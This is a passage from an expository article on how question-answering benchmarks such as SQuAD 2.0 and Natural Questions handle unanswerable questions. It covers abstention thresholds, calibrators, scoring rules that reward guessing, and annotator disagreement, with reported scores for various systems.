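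Unanswerability may not explain the entire drop. The new questions were about single sentences and sometimes had odd wording, such as "Where is the loss?". The SQuAD-trained model scored only 62.4 F1 even on the answerable ones. Yatskar's transfer results are hard to interpret for a similar reason. His model scored 34.3 F1 on QuAC after training on SQuAD 2.0 and 60.6 after training on QuAC itself, but QuAC also requires a system to follow a conversation. Training on SQuAD 2.0 first and then on QuAC raised the score to 62.6.

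Although human-written questions made a harder test in the 2018 comparison, automatically generated ones can be better for training. *AGent* (2023) presents a method for generating them and reports that models trained on the results beat models trained on SQuAD 2.0 when tested on unanswerable questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from several articles. The models trained on generated questions did worse on answerable questions from Natural Questions.

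Models trained on other datasets also transfer poorly. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) used the internal activations of two language models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, to predict whether a question was unanswerable. They trained a classifier on each of four datasets, including SQuAD 2.0 and Natural Questions. The detection rate for unanswerable questions fell by an average of 30.2% on datasets the classifier had not been trained on.

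A simpler method subtracts the average activations for answerable questions from those for unanswerable ones and measures questions against the difference. Its detection rate fell by only 7.4%, which suggests that the models represent something common to unanswerable questions in all four datasets. A classifier can miss this common feature by learning the peculiarities of one dataset.

The objection is therefore strongest on SQuAD 2.0's coverage. A system can do well on questions that conflict with a passage and still fail to detect that a fact is missing. The evidence that the dataset's questions take "little reasoning" is weaker, and systems without large-scale pretraining struggled with them in 2018.

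### Scores since 2018

That difficulty did not last long. Stanford's leaderboard records the progress on the private test questions:

| Date | System | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | DocQA with ELMo | 63.4 | 66.3 |
| November 2018 | BERT | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| March 2019 | BERT + DAE + AoA (ensemble) | 87.15 | 89.47 |
| June 2021 | IE-Net (ensemble) | 90.9 | 93.2 |
| | Human | 86.83 | 89.45 |

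The March 2019 ensemble was the first entry above both human scores, though it led by only 0.02 points in F1. Systems had closed a 23-point gap in ten months, and most of the improvement had already come with BERT.

Recent language models do not beat the leaderboard's best systems without special training. Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026), in *SAGE-QA*, tested several on 10,000 development questions, of which 5,010 have the no-answer label. The untrained models in this table had instructions but no worked examples, while the trained ones had also learned from 87,000 SQuAD 2.0 training questions:

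| Model | EM | Share of "unanswerable" questions it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7 | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.4 | 28.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 56.9 | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained | 94.2 | 5.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 90.9 | 11.9% |

The trained Llama 3.3 70B scored higher than IE-Net (94.2 versus 90.9), but the two systems answered different questions. The development set has been public since 2018, so any of these models may have been trained on its questions and answers. Newer models have since replaced Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the leading models.

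Training on SQuAD 2.0 teaches a model to choose the same words as the annotators, so a higher score does not show that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on it reads better than Claude or Gemini. Of Claude's 1,479 misses, 888 were on answerable questions, where its answer did not exactly match a reference answer. Many of these answers may have been correct.

Some of the answers models give to questions labelled unanswerable may be correct too. Sekharan and colleagues gave these answers to another language model, along with the question and passage but not the official label. It accepted 385 of Claude's 426 answers and 517 of Gemini's 564. The researchers caution that this does not prove the labels wrong, because they used only one automated judge, which could make the same mistakes as the other models.

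The numbers fit the earlier human checks. Claude's accepted answers cover 7.7% of the "unanswerable" questions and Gemini's cover 10.3%, while 7% and 10.9% of such questions were answerable in the two hand-sorted samples. If these are largely the same questions, the best untrained models have little room to improve on this half of the benchmark. The trained Llama 3.3 70B answered only 5.4%, perhaps because it had learned to abstain where the crowdworkers expected it to, even when the passage held an answer. Someone would have to reread the disputed questions to find out.

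Outside SQuAD 2.0, models that write out long chains of reasoning have had particular trouble abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that they fail on unanswerable questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that such models can internally detect that a problem has no solution and still not abstain.

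## How systems decide when to abstain

A system can have reason to abstain either because the passage lacks the answer or because it has low confidence in its answer, even though a better system might get it right. For instance, the SQuAD passage on Victoria's history gives the year when Victoria became a separate colony. A weak system that cannot choose between 1803, 1851 and 1855 should abstain, although the passage contains the answer.

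SQuAD 2.0 gives credit for abstaining only when the passage lacks the answer, so a system that has low confidence in its prediction on an answerable question scores no worse by guessing than by abstaining.

A system that can identify unanswerable questions may be poor at predicting its own mistakes on answerable ones, and vice versa, as Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) found in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They took a BERT model trained on SQuAD 1.1 and tested it on SQuAD 2.0, having it abstain whenever the probability of its best span fell below a cutoff. Even with the highest-scoring cutoff, it reached only 53.1 EM, compared with 48.9 for always abstaining. Training on SQuAD 2.0 instead made almost no difference to how well the model's confidence predicted its mistakes on answerable questions.

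A model trained on SQuAD 1.1 may give a wrong answer a high probability, likely because it is trained only to rank a passage's spans against each other. This may happen with "Bald Eagle Protection Act", for example, if it is the only name in the passage that could pass for a treaty.

### A score for "no answer"

A span model can treat "no answer" as one more candidate. BERT's input begins with a special marker, and the start and end layers can score the marker's vector just as they score the vectors of the passage words. When a training question is unanswerable, the marker counts as the correct start and end, so training on that question lowers the scores of all the spans relative to the marker's. The system adds the marker's start and end scores to get a no-answer score, which it compares with the score of its best span.

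Suppose that, for the unanswerable question about the 1937 treaty, "Bald Eagle Protection Act" gets a score of 6.2 and the no-answer marker gets 5.8. A system that returns the higher-scoring candidate would answer incorrectly. If a span had to beat the marker by at least 1 point, the system would abstain, but it would also abstain on some answerable questions where the correct span led by less than a point.

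Developers usually tune this threshold, the required lead, by trying many values on the development questions and keeping the one with the best F1. The three systems that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested used a variant of this method, in which each system estimated the probability that a question was unanswerable and abstained when it exceeded a tuned threshold. This worked slightly better than choosing the most probable option, possibly because unanswerable questions are rarer in the training set than in the test set.

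### Where the threshold should be

SQuAD 2.0's scoring rule determines the best threshold. Let p be the probability that the question is unanswerable, and let q be the F1 that the system can expect from its best span if the question is answerable. Abstaining earns 1 point with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected score is p. Answering earns nothing on an unanswerable question and q on average on an answerable one, so its expected score is (1 − p)q. The system should abstain when

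p > (1 − p)q, which is the same as p > q / (1 + q)

For q = 0.85, the threshold is 0.85 / 1.85, or about 0.46. For q = 0.3, it falls to about 0.23, because abstaining loses less when the answer's expected score is low. But if the system assigns a probability of 1 to the passage holding an answer, p is 0 and it should answer however small q is.

The threshold of 0.46 applies to the true probability that a question is unanswerable, and a model's estimate may need a different threshold. About a third of the training questions are unanswerable, so the odds are about 1 to 2, compared with about 1 to 1 in the development set. If a model's estimates are accurate for the training mix, the true odds that a development question is unanswerable are therefore about twice the model's estimate. A true probability of 0.46 means odds of 0.85, so the model should abstain when its estimated odds exceed 0.425,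 a probability of about 0.30.

In a service where only one question in ten is unanswerable, the same model would overestimate the odds that a question is unanswerable, and the best cutoff on its own scale would be about 0.79. A threshold tuned on SQuAD 2.0 would make it abstain far too often.

A penalty for wrong answers moves the threshold the other way. Suppose each wrong answer costs w points, and count every answer as simply right or wrong, so that q is the chance that the best span is right if the question is answerable. The expected score for answering becomes (1 − p)q − w[1 − (1 − p)q], and the system should abstain when

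p > [q(1 + w) − w] / [1 + q(1 + w)]

| Penalty w | Threshold for q = 0.60 | Threshold for q = 0.85 | Threshold for q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 3 | always abstain | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 9 | always abstain | always abstain | 0.05 |

The system should always abstain when q is below w / (1 + w), even if the passage is certain to contain the answer. With a penalty, low confidence in its answer can therefore be enough reason to abstain. Under SQuAD 2.0's rule, where w = 0, low confidence in the answer is never enough by itself.

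### Checking the proposed answer

A verifier is a second model that receives the question, the passage and the proposed answer, and judges whether the passage supports that answer. The system abstains if the verifier's score is too low, or combines this score with the no-answer score to decide. For the treaty question, a good verifier should reject "Bald Eagle Protection Act" as the name of the 1937 treaty, because the passage dates that act to 1940.

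Checking whether a passage supports an answer is close to natural language inference, which may be why training on MNLI helped the model that Sulem and colleagues tested. The idea is much older than SQuAD. Kamath and colleagues mention QUALM, a 1977 program that abstained when it could not build a chain of reasoning to support an answer, and IBM's Watson, which had a separate component for validating its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Lavi and colleagues cite the Retrospective Reader, a 2021 neural system by Zhang, Yang and Zhao that adds a verification step to detect unanswerable questions.

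### Questions from a new source

Another kind of second model, called a calibrator, predicts whether the first model's answer is right, without checking whether the passage supports it. Kamath and colleagues used one to study what happens when users ask questions unlike those in the training data.

"Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift" (Kamath et al., 2020) trained a small BERT model on SQuAD 1.1 and tested it on equal mixtures of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other datasets, including NewsQA and Natural Questions. All the questions were answerable. The model got 81% of the SQuAD questions exactly right, but only 18% to 48% of those from the other datasets, depending on the dataset. Abstaining on every question from the other datasets would still have thrown away many correct answers.

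The probability of the best span, the obvious measure of confidence, corresponded to higher accuracy on familiar questions than on unfamiliar ones. When it was 0.6, the answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% on the other datasets. With a single threshold, the model therefore answered too many unfamiliar questions.

The calibrator was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. It used seven numbers: the passage length, the answer length and the probabilities of the five best spans. The researchers trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from a second dataset, then tested it on a mixture of SQuAD and a third. They measured how many questions each method could answer while keeping its accuracy on those questions at 80% or 90%, averaged over all 20 pairs of datasets:

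| Method | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the best span | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| The same, with the second dataset added to BERT's training | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD alone | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the second dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Best possible with this BERT model | 74.9% | 66.6% |

A small sample of unfamiliar questions helped more when it was used to train the calibrator to predict BERT's mistakes than when it was used to train BERT to answer. But even the best calibrator fell far short of the best possible result, especially at 90% accuracy. Part of its success may come from recognizing datasets by the length of their passages. Without passage length as a feature, it answered only 51.7% of the questions at 80% accuracy.

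Some of the remaining gap comes from the scoring. In one pairing, with NewsQA as the second dataset and TriviaQA as the third, the researchers read 100 answers that the calibrator had trusted but exact match had marked wrong. They found 62 of them acceptable.

### Asking a language model to abstain

A user can prompt a chatbot to reply "unanswerable" if the passage does not contain the answer. This needs no extra layer, but the model's threshold for abstaining is hidden. A user with access to the model's probabilities can recover a no-answer score by comparing the probability that the reply begins with "un", the first token of "unanswerable", with the probability that it begins any other way.

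Lavi and colleagues used this score to choose the direction that separates unanswerable from answerable questions in the activations of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They computed a candidate direction for each layer at several positions just before the reply. They then added each candidate to the model's activations and kept the one that raised the score for "un" the most.

To test whether this direction affects the models' decisions, they added or subtracted it at various strengths while the models answered questions from four datasets. At the strongest positive setting, the models abstained on 96.8% of the unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of the answerable ones. At the strongest negative setting, the rates were 19.4% for unanswerable questions and 2.0% for answerable ones.

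Changing the activations along this direction therefore affects whether the models abstain, but does not make them better at judging when they should. The effect is also less surprising because the researchers chose the direction for its influence on the word "unanswerable". Measuring how far unmodified activations point in the direction gives better evidence that it tracks answerability. When used to classify questions from the same dataset, this measure had an average F1, here computed on the two labels, of 83.7 for Llama and 82.4 for Gemma.

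The classifier also needs a suitable threshold. When the researchers took a direction from one dataset but set the threshold on the dataset they were testing, the classifier scored within 2.6% on average of what it scored with a direction from the tested dataset. It scored between 59 and 62 F1 on questions with false presuppositions, and between 71 and 79 on questions without a settled answer.

Newer, more capable models can also fail to abstain when told to. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives example sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, then asks for new translations. In a puzzle about Pali, only one example contains *hoti*, the word for "is", and two questions require that word. Deleting the example should make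 both questions unanswerable.

The researchers made two altered versions of each puzzle, one without a randomly chosen example and one without the example that the most questions depended on. They told the models to use only the examples provided and to write "N/A" where these were insufficient. Excluding puzzles where a model had abstained on the original, GPT-5.4 abstained on none of the 106 altered versions, Gemini on 2 and Claude on 21. Claude abstained about as often after random deletions (10) as after targeted ones (11), so it was probably not reacting to the missing information.

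Some of these puzzles may still have been solvable. The researchers treated a question as unanswerable if it needed a word that appeared only in the deleted example, but a solver can sometimes reconstruct such a word from related forms. The models may also have seen the published puzzles in training. However, Gemini judged 33 of the 46 damaged puzzles unsolvable when the researchers showed it the originals with the answers and asked directly whether the damaged versions could be solved, yet it hardly ever abstained while solving them.

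For part of their benchmark *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues deleted the entire background of school mathematics problems and left only the final question. According to *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), this benchmark showed that training a model to reason can make it worse at abstaining. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues' own results suggest that the amount of reasoning matters much less than the training. When they raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high, the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained fell only from 46.6% to 45.4%.

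### Naming the missing information

Another approach is to judge whether the passage contains enough information before trying to answer. Joren and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "sufficient context" for a text that does, which distinguishes a model's failure to use the text from missing information in the text. They had a language model judge sufficiency directly. In *Knowing What's Missing*, Jain and Garimella (2025) used this method as a baseline for their own, with GPT-4o as the judge.

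Instead of asking whether the information is sufficient, Jain and Garimella ask what is missing:

1. Llama 3.1 8B describes the missing information five times, with some randomness so that the descriptions can differ.
2. A program turns the descriptions into vectors and selects the one most similar to the others.
3. GPT-4o checks whether that information really is absent from the passage. If it finds the information there, the method counts the passage as sufficient.

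Repetition helps because a model's judgement can change between runs. One passage says that the band Metallica earned $43.1 million in 2004 thanks to a tour. When the question was how much the band earned from the tour, the model rated the passage sufficient on one run and insufficient on another, on the grounds that it gave only the year's total.

The final check accepted reasonable inferences at first, and its results varied widely between datasets. Jain and Garimella then changed it to require an explicit statement and tested two of the datasets again:

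| Accuracy | Direct judgement | Missing information, lenient check | Missing information, strict check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue-Full, questions that combine several facts | 59.5% | 72.1% | |
| Questions about BBC articles | 63.9% | 78.8% | |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 82.9% | 69.5% | 84.1% |
| FaithEval | 78.1% | 57.6% | 90.2% |

One FaithEval question asks who owns the rail lines in Victoria. FaithEval deleted the statement that the government owns them, leaving a list of companies that run trains. The lenient check accepted these companies as the owners. Its inferences were more defensible in other cases, where the answer to whether a passage "supports" an answer depends on how much a reader may infer.

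The strict results somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the researchers changed the check after examining its errors on these benchmarks. They also used only the unanswerable part of FaithEval, where a stricter check could hardly lower the score. On SQuAD 2.0, the gain over direct judgement was 1.2 points on a sample of 1,000 questions. The method's advantage is clearer on the first two datasets, where it performed best without this change, although the BBC set has only 264 questions.

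### Models that can search

A model with a search tool can look for a better passage when the first one lacks the answer. But if no passage could answer the question, further searching may turn up something that only looks like an answer. Xie and colleagues studied this with 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable because they were about unknown facts, had false premises or left out details needed to answer them.

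One study tested nine models with and without search, allowing up to ten searches per question. On average, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On unanswerable questions, the share of correct abstentions fell from about 54% to 48%. Most of this fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost only 2.5 points on average, and one of them improved slightly. So for most of these models, search improved accuracy on answerable questions much more than it reduced correct abstentions.

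Abstention seemed to depend more on what the search returned than on the search itself. Another language model classified the retrieved documents by whether they appeared to support an answer or indicated that there was none. Six models abstained on 16% to 20% of unanswerable questions when all the documents seemed to support an answer, and on 89% to 99% when all of them indicated that there was none. Some of this difference may be due to the questions, since the most obviously unanswerable ones probably have more documents indicating that they can't be answered. Such documents made up only 13% to 22% of what the models retrieved, because people mostly write about what they know.

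### Does scoring reward guessing?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that benchmarks are part of the reason models guess and so produce hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements presented as fact. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both wrong answers and "I don't know" earn 0, a model that is right with probability c has an expected score of c from answering and 0 from abstaining, so guessing is the better strategy whenever c is above zero. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains, and developers who optimize for such benchmarks will favour the model that guesses.

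One review of ten popular benchmarks found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. SQuAD 1.1 also gives no credit for abstaining, while SQuAD 2.0 gives credit only when the passage doesn't answer the question.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. If an answer has probability c of being correct, the expected score for giving it is c − (1 − c) × t / (1 − t), which is positive only if c is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5 and 9 for t = 0.9. For t = 0.75 the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.

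They want this rule added to existing benchmarks, because a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence compared with the many benchmarks that reward guessing. They also want each benchmark to state its target explicitly, so that a single model could adjust to each target instead of having to suit an unstated balance between caution and coverage.

One objection is that some false answers are not guesses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a model may repeat a common misconception, and that a confident response may be wrong. A model that is 95% sure of a falsehood will still answer when the confidence target is 0.9, so the new rule helps only if the model's confidence is reasonably accurate.

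Models may also fail to follow the rule. Kalai and colleagues published a later version of their argument in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Moon (2026) recounts in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that that paper's case study found four leading models abstained more as the target rose. But at targets of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below a model that always abstains.

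Moon tested the rule on 12 versions of openly available models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using short factual questions without passages. At a target of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9, which should have made the models abstain more, lowered the abstention rate by less than a percentage point.

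The systems barely used the target even when Moon gave them the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so that they only had to compare the two numbers. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following it exactly.

These results are evidence against the idea that a sentence in the prompt is enough, at least for small models. They bear less on the main argument, that developers would train models differently if benchmarks penalized wrong answers. The evidence on such training is mixed so far. Moon trained one 7-billion-parameter model with four different targets, and it answered fewer questions as the target rose, but its choices of which questions to answer often differed from those of the rule it was trained on.

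Developers can also apply the threshold outside the model, as the SQuAD 2.0 systems did. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, adjusted the resulting probabilities using questions with known answers, and had a program compare them with the target. Raising the target therefore never makes the system abstain less often. The method clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a target of 0.5 when Moon made the adjustments on the test questions. It did worse than that line at 0.75 when the adjustments came from a different dataset, another example of the problem with unfamiliar questions.

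*I-CALM* (2026) states the payoffs for answering and abstaining in a deployed model's prompt, rather than changing the benchmarks. Moon reports that the models tested were much more sensitive to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for a wrong answer.

### The cost of abstaining too often

Making a system abstain more often is easy, but when it abstains on an answerable question, it withholds an answer that might have been right. When Moon forced the 12 models to answer, they got 35% to 61% of the questions right. Models that abstain on 91% of questions can correctly answer at most 9%.

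Milder instructions have smaller costs. In a 50-question test by *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stopped answering questions they should have declined once they had instructions to abstain, but they also abstained on 10% of the answerable ones. Xie and colleagues measured the exchange more precisely for six models with search:

| Prompt | Correct answers to answerable questions | Abstentions on unanswerable questions |
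|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Instruction that abstaining is acceptable | 69.9% | 60.2% |
| Examples of appropriate abstention | 69.6% | 63.4% |
| Model first assesses whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% |

The examples raised the score on unanswerable questions by 13.2 points and lowered it on answerable ones by 1.8. If a correct abstention counts as much as a correct answer, they improve the overall score whenever more than 12% of the questions are unanswerable, since 1.8 / (1.8 + 13.2) = 0.12. For Llama 3.3 70B, the simple instruction lowered the score on answerable questions by 5.5 points and raised it on unanswerable ones by 17.2, so the threshold is 24%. Half of the questions in this test were unanswerable, as in SQuAD 2.0, which makes abstaining readily look more useful than it would be for a service whose users mostly ask answerable questions.

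## Natural Questions: real searches and annotators who disagree

The questions in Natural Questions, a dataset Google released in 2019, are searches that people typed into its search engine. About half have no marked answer on the Wikipedia page that comes with them, though nobody wrote them to be unanswerable. A system receives the question and the whole page. It has to find a long answer, usually the paragraph that holds the information, and a short answer inside it, or report that there is none.

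### Asking without knowing the answer

People who are searching cannot borrow the page's wording, as SQuAD's question writers often did. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, measured one effect of this difference by removing the passages from five datasets and having systems search all of English Wikipedia for the answers. One system used BM25, a standard formula that, like TF-IDF, measures word overlap. The other learned to represent questions and texts as vectors and match them by meaning as well as wording.

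| Share of answers exactly right | Asker knew the answer | Word matching | Learned search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | yes | 33.2% | 20.2% |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | yes | 47.1% | 45.0% |
| Natural Questions | no | 26.5% | 33.3% |
| WebQuestions | no | 17.7% | 36.4% |
| CuratedTrec | no | 21.3% | 30.1% |

Word matching did better on both datasets whose question writers knew the answers and worse on the other three. The SQuAD gap overstates the difference because the dataset's questions come from only 536 articles, which makes it poor for learning to search. On SQuAD's development questions, word matching led by just 1.6 points.

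### From a search to an annotation

Kwiatkowski and colleagues started with queries of at least eight words that several people had entered within a short time. They preferred long queries because these tend to be more complex. They then used handwritten patterns to remove most queries that were not questions. The queries "where does the nature conservancy get its funding" and "american comedian on have i got news for you" both passed, but most "how to" questions did not. Finally, they ran each remaining query through Google and kept it if a Wikipedia page was among the top five results.

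About 50 annotators worked on the data and spent 80 seconds on an average question. A single annotator carried out all three steps:

1. Judge the question before seeing the page. A question is bad if it is ambiguous or incomprehensible, clearly assumes something false, asks for an opinion or does not ask for facts.
2. If the question is good, select the long answer. This is the earliest paragraph, table, list or list item from which a reader could fully infer the answer. If no single element is enough, the annotation is "null", meaning no answer, even when several paragraphs together would do.
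3. Mark the short answer within the long one. It can be one or more names or phrases, a yes or a no, or null.

Annotators found a long answer for 49% of the questions and a short answer for 36%. The 13% with only a long answer need more explanation than a brief phrase can give. Paragraphs make up 73% of the long answers, tables and table rows 20%, and lists and list items 6%. Annotators marked a question null if it was a bad question, or if the page lacked the information or scattered it across several places.

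The training set has 307,373 questions with one annotation each. The 7,830 development questions and 7,842 test questions have five each, from different people.

### Does this page answer the question?

The researchers also collected 25 annotations for each of 302 questions to see how much annotators agree. For one of these questions, 13 annotators found a long answer on the page and 12 found none. On other questions, annotators agreed that there was an answer but not on where it was. Given the question "name the substance used to make the filament of bulb" and the page on incandescent light bulbs, annotators chose seven different passages that mention tungsten filaments.

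Short answers varied more. For "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle", the 25 annotators gave 11 distinct answers, all of them correct:

- Six marked "to the lungs", four "the lungs" and four "lungs".
- Six wanted more detail and marked longer phrases, such as one that traces the blood through a valve into the left and right main pulmonary arteries.
- Five decided that the passage had no adequate short answer.

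The first three groups differ over where the span begins and ends, which is a familiar problem. The last two disagree about what the searcher wanted to know, and nothing in the question or the page shows who is right. This question is an extreme case. Across the whole sample, the most common short answer to a question made up 64% of the short answers annotators gave, and the most common long answer made up 83% of the long ones.

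Four of the researchers, who had written the annotation guidelines, then judged 139 of the long answers. Each judged alone first, and then they met to agree on one of three categories for each answer. An answer is *correct* if it is right beyond reasonable doubt, *debatable* if a reasonable person could either accept or doubt it, and *wrong* if there is no convincing evidence for it. The researchers repeated the procedure for short answers.

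| | Correct | Debatable | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 59% | 31% | 10% |
| Short answers | 51% | 33% | 16% |

Kwiatkowski and colleagues count debatable answers as good ones, which gives the annotations a precision of 90% for long answers and 84% for short ones. They also say an annotator would be justified in leaving a debatable answer unmarked. Nearly a third of the long answers were debatable, so even the people who wrote the rules had not settled whether those pages answered the questions.

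Disagreement among the 25 annotators corresponded to these categories. When more than 80% of them found an answer, the experts nearly always judged it correct, and when fewer than 20% did, it tended to be wrong. Most of the disagreement in between concerned debatable answers, so carelessness is unlikely to explain most of it. However, the sample is small, and the experts were judging a process they had designed.

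### The two-of-five rule

If at least two of the five annotators gave a long answer, a system must return a long answer that at least one of them chose to be scored as correct. If fewer than two did, it must return null. Short answers are scored the same way.

Suppose that 40% of all possible annotators would give the same long answer to a question and the other 60% would give null. The benchmark draws five of them at random. The probability that at most one gives the answer is

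0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴ = 0.078 + 0.259 = 0.337

Null is therefore right with probability 0.337, and answering is right with probability 0.663. The best system answers, although most annotators would not.

If a share p of annotators would give the answer, the two choices are equally good when

(1 − p)⁵ + 5p(1 − p)⁴ = 0.5

which gives p ≈ 0.314. Above that share, a system should answer. An annotator from the same pool, whose own response is an answer with probability p and null otherwise, does worse than this over a wide range:

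| Share who would answer | Answering is right | Null is right | A random annotator is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 40% | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| 60% | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| 80% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

At 40%, the best system is right two thirds of the time and a person less than half the time. To do this, the system only needs to predict that about four people in ten would accept the answer, which doesn't require understanding the page any better than that person does.

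The calculation changes somewhat when annotators choose different passages. If 20% of annotators would pick one paragraph and 20% another, a system that returns the first is right with probability 0.54, because sometimes none of the five annotators will have picked it. It is still more likely to be right than a system that returns null.

The researchers chose two as the cutoff partly because of the expert judgments. The experts judged only 8 of the 122 long answers to questions that at least 40% of annotators had answered to be wrong, compared with more than a third of the other 17. With a cutoff of three, systems would have lost points for many answers that a searcher would find useful.

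### People, pooled people and the first systems

F1 on Natural Questions is calculated over whole questions, whereas SQuAD's F1 is calculated over shared words. Precision is the share of a system's answers that are right. Recall is the share it answers correctly among the questions that require an answer. A correct null doesn't directly raise precision or recall, but a wrong answer in its place would lower precision.

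| F1 on development questions | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first paragraph | 27.8 | |
| Answer to the most similar training question | 32.4 | |
| DocumentQA | 46.1 | 35.7 |
| DecAtt + DocReader | 54.8 | 31.4 |
| Single annotator | 73.4 | 57.5 |
| Twenty annotators combined | 87.2 | 75.7 |

The human scores come from the questions with 25 annotations. For the last row, the researchers pooled 20 of the annotations and tested the result against the other five. The pooled answer was null if fewer than eight of the 20 annotations contained an answer, and otherwise it was the most common answer among them. Pooling added 13.8 points on long answers because it estimates what most people would mark.

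A system can learn to make the same estimate from 307,373 training annotations, even though each question there has only one. If many similar questions exist, some with answers and some with null, the model's probabilities can come close to the shares in the table of probabilities above. A long-answer score between 73.4 and 87.2 would thus beat one person's score without showing that the system reads better than that person. Google calls the pooled scores a human "upper bound", but the scoring rule allows a system to exceed them by estimating the shares better than 20 votes do.

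The first systems scored far below either figure. DecAtt + DocReader used a model from natural language inference to choose the long answer and a span model to find the short answer inside it. Its long-answer F1 was 65.1 when the answer was a paragraph but only 32.0 when it was a list, because lists were rare in its training data. When the researchers kept only questions with both a long and a short answer, so that the system never had to decide whether to answer, its long-answer F1 rose from 54.8 to 68.0.

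Of the Wikipedia pages in the development set, 79% are also in the training set, so a program could find the training question on the same page that shared the most words with the new one and copy its answer. This method, shown in the second row of the table, scored only 32.4, but that is more than half the score of the best early system, which read the text.

### The open version

Many researchers now use a version of Natural Questions without the Wikipedia pages, usually called NQ-Open. It comes from the experiment by Lee and colleagues, who kept only the questions with short answers and discarded answers of more than five tokens (words or pieces of words). Each remaining question has one or more reference answers. There are 79,168 questions for training, 8,757 for development and 3,610 for testing. A system may search for evidence or answer from memory, and its answer counts as correct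 if it exactly matches any reference answer.

The change turned a test of reading one page into a test of finding facts, which is closer to what a search engine has to do. But a correct answer string no longer shows that the system found support for it. Lee and colleagues give the example "How many districts are in the state of Alabama?", whose reference answer is "seven". Wikipedia also describes Alabama as one of seven states that tax food at the same rate as other goods, and a system that took "seven" from that sentence would be marked correct.

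The open version also gives no credit for abstaining, since every remaining question has a reference answer. *Beyond Timestamps* (2026), which uses the dataset, scores a missing answer 0, the same as a wrong one. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had seen deciding whether to answer as a core part of the task, and they based their objection to SQuAD 2.0 on this.

The open version of Natural Questions also dropped the record of annotator disagreement. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) found that its test set includes a question if even one of the five original annotators gave a short answer. For 33.9% of the test questions, most of the annotators had marked null. When only one of the five had answered, the original rule requires null, but the open version requires that annotator's answer.

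This selection also makes the test questions different from the training and development questions, which had one annotator each. A question that half of all annotators would answer has a 50% chance of entering the development set, but a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of entering the test set. The test set therefore overrepresents questions that annotators found hard to answer.

The difference doesn't show in ordinary scores because test questions also have more reference answers to match, an average of 1.8 compared with 1.2. Min and colleagues' system scored 42.0% on the development set and 42.2% on the test set. When they accepted only the first reference answer, it scored 38.8% and 31.1%.

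### Ambiguous, incomplete and outdated answers

The original annotators saw one page per question. Min and colleagues had crowdworkers search all of English Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions from the open version of Natural Questions, and rewrite the question to fit each answer. More than half of the development and test questions had multiple answers.

The ambiguity often appears only after some reading. For example, "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" has two possible answers, because the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. In a sample of 100 ambiguous questions, the most common cause, at 39%, was uncertainty about which event the question referred to. Another 23% could refer to more than one person or thing, such as two American football players named Clay Matthews.

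"More than half" may overstate the practical problem, since most people who ask when a film came out probably mean its cinema release. However, Min and colleagues looked at 15 cases where their system had found only one of several answers. In four, its answer was arguably the most likely, but in the other 11 they saw no good reason to prefer it.

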